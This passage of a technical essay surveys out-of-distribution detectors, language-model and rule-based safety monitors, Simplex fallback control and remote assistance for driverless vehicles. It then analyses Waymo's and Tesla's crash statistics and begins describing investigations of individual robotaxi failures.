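Detectors of out-of-distribution inputs usually compute one number for each input and raise an alarm if that number crosses a threshold. The simplest ones use a classifier's confidence. If a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs gives "dog" a probability of 0.98, the detector treats the photograph as familiar, but it raises an alarm if the higher of the two probabilities is only 0.55.

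Another common method uses *features*, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final answer. It measures how far an input's features lie from the average for the nearest class:

distance(x) = min over classes c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here e(x) is the feature list, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ describes how much the features normally vary. This is the Mahalanobis distance, and a large value suggests an unfamiliar input.

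Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither number measures unfamiliarity. A cat-and-dog classifier has learned only what separates cats from dogs, so it may confidently call an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane shares the features it uses to identify dogs. In one demonstration, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as less familiar than a known object only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped.

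The opposite error also occurs, because familiar objects can be hard to identify. Jiang's team, for example, had to separate half-hidden cars from rare objects.

Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of trouble for a driving system. Spilled oil can make a car skid, but it is part of ordinary dry-day driving, so a perfect out-of-distribution detector would correctly not flag it. A new model of van is unfamiliar, but the car will probably handle it well. The car needs a warning that it is about to make a mistake, which is harder to test for than novelty.

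### Results on photographs

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested 21 detectors on a strong image classifier that knows 1,000 kinds of object. They set each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, then counted how many unfamiliar ones also got through. These are some of the results, using whichever detector did best on each benchmark:

| Unfamiliar images | Wrongly accepted as familiar |
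|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% |
| NINCO, which people checked image by image | 16.9% |
| IN1k-OOD, the hardest earlier benchmark | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

The new benchmark consists of 655 images that human annotators had mistakenly labelled as one of the 1,000 known classes. One shows a Denison barb, a fish they had labelled an electric ray. Such images are more like the road worker's loose stop sign than a flood, because they look like members of a known class.

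Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which can compare an image with written names. Their detector checks whether an image matches the 1,000 known names better than a list of other names. With about 19,600 other names suggested by a language model, the best vision-language model accepted 51% of the unfamiliar images. When the researchers supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, this fell to 6%. The model could distinguish these objects from known ones well when their names were listed in advance, but nobody can list the names of unanticipated objects.

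A developer also cannot easily choose the best detector in advance. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compares detectors across 17 image domains. The Mahalanobis distance had the lowest average error but failed almost completely on ImageNet, the source of the 1,000 classes above. A detector based on lists of names had no failure that extreme but did badly on handwritten digits.

### Results on road scenes

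Road anomaly detectors score each pixel or laser point rather than the whole image. Researchers usually set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of anomalous pixels, then measure the share of normal pixels it also flags. On the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, a standard benchmark, this false-alarm rate fell from 40.8% for a 2022 method to 2.0% for UNO, a 2024 method, according to figures collected in *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026).

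Much of that progress disappears on a different benchmark. Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, tested detectors on ISSU, a newer collection of road scenes, after training them on another data set:

| Detector | Normal pixels flagged, SegmentMeIfYouCan | Normal pixels flagged, ISSU |
|---|---|---|
| UNO | 2.0% | 92.9% |
| EAM | 4.1% | 95.4% |
| SAFe | 4.1% | 16.9% |

EAM and SAFe tied on the older benchmark, so a developer who tested only on that benchmark would have had no reason to prefer either. The ISSU figures are slightly unfair to UNO, which ranked the clearest anomalies higher than SAFe did. UNO failed on the hardest few per cent, which it could catch only by flagging nearly everything. SAFe estimates how probable each part of the image is under the training data, using the same kind of density model as Jiang's rareness score. It takes 7.7 seconds per image, during which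 a car at 25 miles per hour travels about 85 metres.

*Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) points out that standard benchmarks score only pixels on the road and pavement, so they don't penalise a detector for false alarms on trees and buildings.

Another weakness, according to Mu and colleagues, is that detectors rely on odd textures. A traffic cone or rubbish bin is normal at the roadside and dangerous in the lane, but its texture is the same in both places. They made about 6,000 training images by moving such objects onto the road. Training a detector on one kind of anomaly can evidently make it worse at detecting another. Theirs did very well on SegmentMeIfYouCan, with 2.5% false alarms, but on a benchmark of small obstacles it flagged 11.6% of normal pixels, compared with 0.5% for a rival. Mu and colleagues attribute this to their detector's reliance on the layout of the scene.

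### When detection can be learned

Some of these failures may have no general solution. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. During testing, inputs come from a mixture of the familiar distribution and one the algorithm has never sampled. Detection is learnable if, with enough familiar examples, the algorithm's error gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable error. This must hold for every pair of distributions under consideration.

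Detection is not learnable if any pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions is allowed. When both distributions can produce the same input, the best answer depends on how often the unfamiliar one does, and the training data contain no information about that. Fang and colleagues also proved impossibility results for distributions that never overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened those impossibility results by removing restrictions on the detector and on how the number of examples may vary.

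A simplified example shows why separation is not enough. Suppose a car has driven through water 0, 1, 2 and 3 centimetres deep. Those examples don't determine whether the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar depths is 3.1 centimetres or 10.

Detection becomes possible if every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one and the developer knows τ. The developer can then have the detector accept only inputs within τ of a training example. No unfamiliar input will pass, and false alarms become rarer as examples fill in the familiar region. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this works, and that if the familiar region has a limited size, the developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

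Such a gap may separate an elephant in the road from ordinary traffic, but it does not separate a flood from a wet road, because water depth varies continuously between the two. The rule can also raise many false alarms in heavy-tailed environments. Its false-alarm rate is the probability of a familiar input that is not close to any training example, which is a form of missing mass. If there are many kinds of harmless oddity, each very rare, the training data will miss many of them and the detector will keep raising alarms about them.

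Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) conclude in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, a longer version of the work, that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm". Their positive results apply when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in content and style. This agrees fairly well with the results on the photographs, where detectors did best on plants and worst on objects that people had also confused.

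### Ten false alarms for each true one

When emergencies are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its error rate is low. Suppose a car meets one emergency per 10,000 miles, and its monitor checks once per mile, catches every emergency and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of the other checks. In 10,000 miles it raises one true alarm and about ten false ones, so about one alarm in eleven is real.

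In general, if a fraction p of checks involve an emergency, the monitor catches a share t of them, and its false-alarm rate is f, then

P(emergency | alarm) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.0001, t = 1 and f = 0.001, this gives 0.09. Checking once per mile is also far too slow for driving. At 25 miles per hour, 10,000 miles takes 400 hours, and a monitor that checks once a second makes 1.44 million checks:

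| Frequency of checks | False alarms per true one | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| Once a mile | 10 | 9% |
| Once a second | 1,440 | 0.07% |

Consecutive checks examine nearly the same scene, so many of those 1,440 alarms would come in bursts. A developer can ignore any alarm that lasts less than a second, which helps with random flickers but not with a shadow that looks wrong the whole time it is in view.

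*ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) evaluated its detector on 1,960 laser scans containing 194 million points, of which 87,499 belonged to unexpected objects. Adding camera images to a laser-based detector reduced the false-alarm rate at 95% detection from 34.9% to 10.6%. The improved detector still flagged 20.55 million normal points and about 83,000 anomalous ones, or 247 normal points for every anomalous one. This isn't a count of unnecessary stops, because a car would group points into objects before reacting. But an average scan would contain about 10,500 wrongly flagged points and 42 correctly flagged ones, so the grouping step would still have to filter out nearly all the flagged points.

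Whether ten false alarms per true alarm is acceptable depends on what the car does in response. In the example with one check per mile, a false alarm occurs about every 40 hours of driving. Passengers would hardly notice if the car eased off the accelerator that often, but emergency braking on a motorway every 40 hours could easily cause more crashes than it prevented. A sensible design would therefore respond mildly to weak alarms and drastically only when the evidence is strong.

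### Asking for help with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable confidence scores into a guarantee. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a system that lets a robot decide when to ask a person. In the paper's example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal.

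A language model proposes several possible actions, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. KnowNo then decides which options to keep:

1. Before using the robot, the developers collect calibration cases, such as 400 instructions with known correct actions.
2. For each case, they calculate 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct action. A high score means the model did badly.
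3. To be right in 90% of new cases, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and take number 361, which is 90% of 401, rounded up. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. In a new case, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.
5. If one option remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both remain options and the robot asks which one to use. If the model gives them 0.90 and 0.05, the robot goes ahead with the plastic one.

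The guarantee assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the 400 calibration cases. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 401 positions in the combined ranking. The score has a 361/401 chance, just over 90%, of being among the lowest 361, and in those cases the options kept include the correct action. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate, but a poor model leaves more options, so the system asks for help more often. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with.

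A robot's earlier actions affect the situations it meets later, so the steps of a long task are not independent cases. Ren and colleagues therefore treat each whole task as one case and score it by the model's lowest confidence in any correct step.

The method's reliance on similar cases limits its use for rare events. If none of the calibration kitchens contained a metal bowl, the model could give the wrong option a score of 0.99, and the robot would go ahead without asking. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so if 1% of them involve a rare hazard, a robot could get all of those wrong and still succeed in more than 90% of cases overall.

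Solving this by demanding a much higher success rate takes a lot of data. To guarantee a failure rate of at most ε without keeping every option every time, a developer needs at least 1/ε − 1 calibration cases. For one failure in a million, that is 999,999 cases, each with a known correct answer. The guarantee also assumes that the person who answers is always right.

### Language models as monitors

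A detector that looks for strange textures will miss a stop sign printed on a billboard. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi et al., 2023) tried to catch such cases by giving a language model a written description of what a car's cameras detected and asking whether anything might cause trouble. A truck carrying traffic lights is a typical example. Each light is familiar, and only its place on the truck shows that the car should ignore it.

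Because language models are slow, Rohan Sinha and colleagues (2024) used two stages in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*. A fast check compares the current scene with past experience. If the scene looks unusual, a larger model reasons about which fallback to use while the controller follows a path that keeps the possible fallbacks available.

A ship monitor in *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) uses a similar quick check and starts a fallback manoeuvre that keeps the vessel safe until a person takes control. In a small test with artificial hazards, the check detected every hazard and gave false alarms on about 4% of normal images. At one check a second, that would be about 144 false alarms an hour.

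*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks the car's behaviour instead of the strangeness of the scene. A vision-language model takes up to 2.5 seconds of video and predicts whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. The monitor then compares this prediction with what the car did. Braking for a stop sign on a billboard and driving over a charged fire hose both count as mistakes.

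On 235 generated clips, the monitor caught 85 of 110 inappropriate responses and gave false alarms on 15 of 125 appropriate ones. A simpler version that judged the video in one step caught 59 and gave 9 false alarms. All the clips showed unusual scenes, so the monitor's false-alarm rate of 12% may not apply to ordinary driving.

The monitor was much worse at catching the more dangerous type of error. In a variant where people had marked the moment of decision in each clip, it caught 65 of 70 unnecessary reactions, such as braking for a billboard, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, such as driving over a hose. This variant also took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor, which is too slow to prevent a crash. It could still be used to search recordings for mistakes that a simple trigger would miss.

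Members of the same group had already built a much faster monitor. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision-language model compressed to take about half a second per check, so it can run once or twice a second alongside the main driving software. When it detects a hazard, it triggers a switch to a safe mode. But one compression method reduced the share of hazards it caught to 10.6%, so developers have to repeat their tests on the version that will run in the car.

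### A simple controller behind a complex one

The standard arrangement for transferring control after a monitor raises an alarm is *Simplex*, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller does the normal work as well as it can, but has not been proven safe. A simple controller, which engineers have verified, is the backup. A switch monitors the system and transfers control to the simple controller while that controller can still recover the system.

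For a car approaching an obstacle, the simple controller might do nothing except brake. If the car is travelling at speed v, the system takes a time T to react and the brakes slow the car at a rate a, the handover must begin when the obstacle is at least this far away:

d = vT + v²/(2a)

An engineer only has to verify this rule and the braking. The neural network can output anything, because the switch will override it in time. Formal driving rules apply the same idea to traffic.

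The formula also shows what a slow monitor costs. With braking at 4 m/s², and ignoring any wait before the check begins, a car needs to detect the hazard from at least these distances:

| Time for one check | At 25 mph (11 m/s) | At 70 mph (31 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds (Runwal and colleagues) | 21 metres | 136 metres |
| 7.7 seconds (SAFe) | 100 metres | 359 metres |
| 46.9 seconds (Adejumo and colleagues) | 531 metres | 1,574 metres |

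Like the safe-distance rule, Simplex protects against a bad decision by the complex controller, but not against a bad measurement that both controllers use.

Waymo has a separate onboard layer that checks every path its driving software proposes. According to Waymo, the layer tests each path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the path breaks one of them or risks a collision. As in Simplex, a separate component can overrule the main one. But Waymo describes the layer as "AI-based" and says it uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so it is probably not simple enough to verify in the way Sha had in mind.

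A learned checker may catch dangers that a few lines of braking code would miss. It may also miss the same dangers as the system it checks, particularly if both learned from the same recordings or rely on the same object detection. Waymo's description of its checking layer gives no figures for how often the layer rejects a path or how often it should have. The most useful figure would be the share of the driving software's serious mistakes that the layer misses.

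### Where stopping is safe

A driverless car's usual last resort is the minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. Stopping works well on a quiet street at low speed. A car at 25 miles per hour can brake gently to a halt within a few seconds, and drivers behind it have time to react.

On a motorway, a car that stops in its lane becomes a hazard itself. Suppose a following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The driver needs about 27 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour but about 129 metres from 70, and a crash at full speed would involve about eight times as much energy. The car should therefore try to reach the hard shoulder or an exit. This fallback is of limited use if perception has failed, because the car still has to steer and watch traffic on the way.

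An aeroplane can't stop in the air, and the nearest runway may be many minutes away, so its fallback has to be something else that can fly it, such as a simpler autopilot or a human pilot. A small drone can hover, but only until its battery runs down. Even a slow car sometimes needs to do more than stop, because staying put could be the worst choice if it recognises a flood only after driving into it.

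In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the definition of the minimal risk condition is too loose and that SAE J3016, the document that defines levels of driving automation, should set a minimum standard for it. Without such a standard, a company could count almost any stop as a successful fallback, including one that blocks an ambulance. A level 4 vehicle must manage its own fallback, while a level 3 vehicle can rely on a person to take over. Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the right classification for a car that waits for remote assistance by pausing in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not.

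### Remote assistance

When a car has stopped or slowed because it is unsure, a distant person can often work out what to do. Koopman gives four conditions for this to be safe:

1. **The car must know when to ask.** This is the recognition problem again. If the car confidently mistakes a flood for a wet road, no request goes out.
2. **The assistant must understand the situation.** A live picture may not be enough. To tell whether a person on the ground has tripped or been hit by the car, the assistant may need to see what happened earlier.
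3. **The assistant must have enough time and control.** Understanding a complicated scene can take tens of seconds or longer, and company rules may prevent the assistant from moving the car.
4. **The assistant's mistakes must be rare enough.** If a car asks about the colour of a traffic light because it can't tell, it has no good way to notice a wrong answer before driving through a red light.

The time limit makes remote assistance much more useful for a car stuck behind a strange roadblock than for one about to hit something. In an emergency, the car has to reach a safe state by itself before anyone can help.

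False alarms make the fourth condition harder to meet. If ten of every eleven requests are unnecessary, an assistant who always approves the car's plan will be right ten times out of eleven, and may become careless about the other one. More requests also require more staff. If 1,000 cars each send one request an hour and each request takes a minute to handle, about 17 assistants are busy on average. If some event makes every car send a request every five minutes, the company needs 200.

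Smith describes further ways for remote assistance to fail when many cars need it at once. A power cut may also take down the wireless network, a poor system for prioritising requests can add to the delay, and one stuck robotaxi can block another that has already received its answer. The car may also reject the assistant's advice because its software classifies the suggested action as unsafe. This check protects against some human mistakes, but it could leave the car stuck in the situations where its software is least reliable at judging safety.

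Companies describe the human role as small. After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo said in a statement quoted by Smith that its cars can treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but that a car "may occasionally request a confirmation check". On this account, the car already has a plan and a person approves it. Koopman, however, considers such help essential to acceptable safety when cars meet edge cases. He also says that by relying on remote assistants, the industry has "already admitted defeat" on covering the heavy tail through training.

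Companies' reliance on assistants shows that they don't trust their current systems to handle every situation alone. It is weaker evidence that training could never cover enough of the tail, since a company might keep assistants as an inexpensive backup while its cars improved. Koopman says only that the problem is unlikely to be solved in the foreseeable future.

Companies could settle part of this disagreement with their own records. Each time a car asked for help, it could save what it would have done without an answer, and engineers could later simulate the consequences. The important number is how many of the plans that assistants rejected would have led to a crash. A high rate of agreement between cars and assistants would not show that the help is optional, because most requests may be false alarms. The simulations would also miss cases in which the car should have asked for help and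 didn't, so engineers would have to look for those in recordings of drives without requests.

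## Crash statistics from deployed fleets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five American metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel. No other company has published a comparable record. The record reflects the combined effect of everything Waymo does, including training, simulation, monitors and remote staff, and doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Waymo and human drivers

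On its Safety Impact page, Waymo compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo shows its confidence intervals only as error bars on charts. The ranges below come from a Poisson calculation on Waymo's crash counts, which treats the human rate as exact.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
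|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–100% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
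| Injury, motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Injury, front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and in most of them the Waymo was probably the car in front. Jang (2026) examined federal crash reports from all operators in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* and found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was struck about eight times as often as it struck another vehicle. Abrupt braking could cause some of these crashes, but Jang found no sign of it in how the cars were moving at impact.

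### How the human benchmark works

The method comes from a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. They build the benchmark roughly like this:

1. They take police-reported crashes and miles driven from state records for the counties where Waymo operates. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.
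2. They count crashed vehicles, not crashes. A collision between two human drivers counts twice, because both cars' miles are in the total. Without this step, Waymo would look nearly twice as bad as it should.
3. They weight the human rate by where Waymo drives. Suppose people have 2 crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 6 downtown, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 2.8, but a robotaxi that does 80% of its driving downtown should be compared with 5.2.
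4. For injury crashes, they add an allowance for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police.

Without the last step, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 700, but Waymo's reduction falls only from 82% to 74%. The figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments don't include this adjustment, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat better than they are.

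The human benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, because the mileage records are annual averages. It also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Car age doesn't seem to explain much of the gap between Waymo and human drivers. In an insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. No crash rate exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

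### Independent checks

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read the federal crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

The results varied widely by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for injury crashes in San Francisco is a 90% reduction. The two San Francisco figures aren't directly comparable because the IIHS figure includes crashes that only damaged property and its data end in 2024. Waymo's weighting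 towards busier streets may also account for some of the difference. For injury crashes across all four cities, IIHS found an 81% reduction, close to Waymo's own result.

Another problem, according to Jang, is that an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. About half of the driverless crashes in the federal data involved cars with no passenger. Among the more serious crashes from 2021 to 2024, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The driverless figure rises to 44% for cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap.

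Adjusting for cars that crash with no passengers aboard would shrink Waymo's advantage but not remove it. If all of Waymo's crashes injured people as often as those with passengers aboard, its 183 injury crashes would become roughly 285, still 72% below the human benchmark. Waymo also notes that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its crashes with airbag deployment were also 82% below the human benchmark.

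### Tesla's two records

According to Electrek, Tesla's published figures show one major collision per 5.3 million miles when customers use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. Experts object that Tesla's method of counting crashes differs from the one used in the federal data it cites for comparison.

Even with better counting, the crash rate of a supervised fleet would reflect both the software and the drivers who correct it. Suppose the software makes a mistake that would cause a crash once every 100,000 miles, and drivers catch 98% of those mistakes. The fleet then has one crash per 5 million miles. Software that makes such a mistake once every million miles, with drivers who catch only 80%, has the same crash rate. Without drivers, the first system would crash ten times as often as the second. The share of mistakes that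 drivers catch can also change over time, because supervising is monotonous and people come to trust the system too much.

Tesla's robotaxis in Austin reported 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles up to February 2026. Electrek puts this at about four times the human rate in similar conditions, but companies have to report minor crashes that people often don't. IIHS classed only 22% of the automated-vehicle crashes it studied as likely to be reported to the police. Applying that share to Tesla gives about three crashes, or 3.9 per million miles. The human rate in the IIHS study was 4.06, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. Tesla's true share is probably higher, because a 2025 rule change removed many trivial incidents from the federal reports.

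Three crashes are too few to tell whether the crash rate is half or double the human rate. More than half of those miles must also have been driven with a safety monitor aboard, since Tesla's total without one had reached only 380,000 by late July. The 10 million autonomous miles that Tesla announced in December may also include miles driven with a monitor.

### What a good average can hide

Most human crashes happen in familiar ways. Intersection collisions between vehicles account for about 40% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and nearly half of Waymo's total reduction in such crashes. A car that always pays attention and obeys traffic lights can do very well on these figures without handling unusual situations well.

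Waymo argues that its crash rates would not be so low if its cars couldn't handle many of the challenging situations that people meet in a lifetime of driving. That is fair for situations its fleet meets regularly, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but it doesn't extend to events as rare as floods, where failing every time might barely change the crash rate. If Waymo's cars met a flooded road once every 10 million miles, drove into the water every time, and injured someone one time in ten, they would have met 27 floods so far and added about three injury crashes to a total of 183.

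The record is even weaker evidence about any single rare, potentially fatal hazard. If a hazard has caused no serious crash in 271 million miles, the data rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one such crash per 90 million miles. For comparison, human drivers have roughly one death per 83 million miles from all causes.

Some failures also never appear as crashes. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman counts blocking a fire engine or passing a stopped school bus as a safety incident even if nobody is hurt. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found disruptions to emergency services and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's comparison also leaves out any collision in which nothing touched its car, such as a crash between two other cars caused by a stalled robotaxi.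 Police data for human drivers have the same omission.

Koopman objects more broadly that a lower average can hide a "risk hot spot". In a deliberately extreme example, self-driving cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a marked crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light, which few people would accept. Waymo's figures so far are somewhat reassuring about pedestrians in general, with 7 injury crashes against 93 expected, but they don't separate out children or road workers.

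### Failures that affect many cars at once

Confidence intervals like those in the table assume that crashes happen independently, but cars running the same software can fail together, as hundreds of Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Suppose a similar event, with no sign of the danger in earlier crash data, caused 20 serious crashes in one night. Waymo's count would jump from 3 to 23, far outside the range that the earlier record suggested, yet its average crash rate would still be 60% lower than the human benchmark.

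San Diego's transit agency raised this concern when Waymo applied to expand its passenger service. It cited the power cut and feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the expansion in August. The commission's staff ruled that the agency's objections were outside the scope of their review, and that whether the cars could operate safely on public roads was a matter for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. But they had asked Waymo to describe its procedures for major disruptions.

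### Too few deaths to compare

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At a rate of 1.2, human drivers would have caused 2.4 deaths over 200 million miles and 3.3 over Waymo's 271.3 million. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer deaths more than a third of the time, so a count of two would be no evidence of improvement. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor benchmark for city streets.

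Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers the mileage too low. The 95% reduction in serious crashes makes a lower death rate likely but doesn't guarantee it, since a rare failure at freeway speed could often be fatal while adding very little to the number of injury crashes. RAND calculated that a car 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive 11 billion miles to show it, but a much larger improvement would take fewer miles to show.

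Koopman points out that every software update or expansion into a new area can make earlier miles a weaker guide to current safety. Waymo combines data from all its software versions to get enough miles, and replies that recent miles make up a growing share. About 100 million of its 271 million miles came in the first half of 2026.

### The helpers' share of the record

Waymo's safety record, like that of Tesla's supervised system, is partly due to people. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, how often their remote assistants intervene. All refused to say, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. Markey's 2026 investigation also found that Waymo was the only one of the seven to use overseas assistants, and that a substantial share of its assistants had no American driving licence. The delay between car and assistant varied widely, and each company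 set its own safe limit.

Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports data from California's regulator showing 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026. That is one stop every 206 miles, and about 800 for every collision.

The number of these stops is a poor guide to how much the safety record depends on them. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and human drivers have 3.77. If about one stop in 1,600 would have ended in an injury crash without help, the cars alone would be no safer than people. But a stopped car would usually stay where it was, so the more likely result without remote assistants is many blocked streets. The cars avoid intersection collisions almost entirely on their own, because these happen too fast for remote help. The assistants probably matter most in strange situations, which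 the crash table covers least.

### Growth and new kinds of failure

Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles in March 2026 (Hawkins, 2026, *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*). By November it had 4,488, and it recalled all of them over two faults (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). If the fleet's mileage doubles, its crash rate per mile has to halve to keep the number of crashes the same.

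In California, Waymo's mileage rose 18% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while its reported collisions of any size fell from 291 to 201. The rate per million miles fell from about 10 to 6.0, the lowest of the seven quarters with comparable data. Some of that drop may be due to the cars driving more miles without passengers, but Hubbard notes that collisions per ride also fell by roughly 29%.

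Serious crashes also seem to have stayed rare as mileage grew. Waymo reported a 92% reduction after 170.7 million miles, through December 2025. If the human benchmark has changed little since then, that works out to about three serious crashes, the same number as after 271.3 million miles. However, Waymo doesn't count a crash as serious until it has the police report, so the latest ones may be missing from the count.

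Remote assistance shows no such improvement. Stops per mile were the same in both quarters, so the number of stops grew in proportion to miles driven. The cars may have been no better at handling confusing scenes, or harder territory may have offset improvements in the software.

The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars in 15 American cities that keep meeting situations they aren't prepared for. A growing fleet would likely produce more such reports even if its cars were steadily improving, because it drives more miles. In spring 2026 the fleet was driving about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, it would meet a once-per-50-million-mile event about four times a year. It probably would not have met one in the company's first 7.1 million driverless miles.

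Waymo's expansion into new cities has not so far caused a visible rise in common crashes. In Atlanta, the newest area in the comparison, Waymo had about 7 injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, against 56 expected from human drivers. But the comparison covers only five of the 15 cities, because the other ten are too new, and none of the five gets much snow. In California, Waymo's reporting area has grown from five counties to 18, although the service itself will expand gradually.

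Waymo's cars have done much worse on freeways. The company stopped using freeways for more than two months in the spring and summer, and returned at the end of July. Between 1 October and 6 November, at least eight of its cars drove into closed freeway lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). That is more than one a week, which is hardly rare for a fleet this size. Waymo updated the software on 6 November to fix the problem, but a few days later three more cars entered coned-off lanes. California then banned Waymo from its freeways. The 95% reduction in serious crashes doesn't cover these roads, because Waymo's comparison is limited to surface streets.

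## Investigations of individual failures

Crash rates measure how often a fleet does harm but don't explain why. The best public evidence on causes comes from investigations of single events. In the United States, two agencies publish most of these investigations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can demand a recall, which for a robotaxi usually means new software. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines causes and recommends changes but can't order them.

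### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right-hand side of a school bus that was letting children off. It stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and away along its left side. It passed the crossing arm (a bar that swings out from the front of the bus) close to the children, and then the extended stop arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident and opened a federal inquiry on 17 October. The agency had only one media report, but because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, it thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

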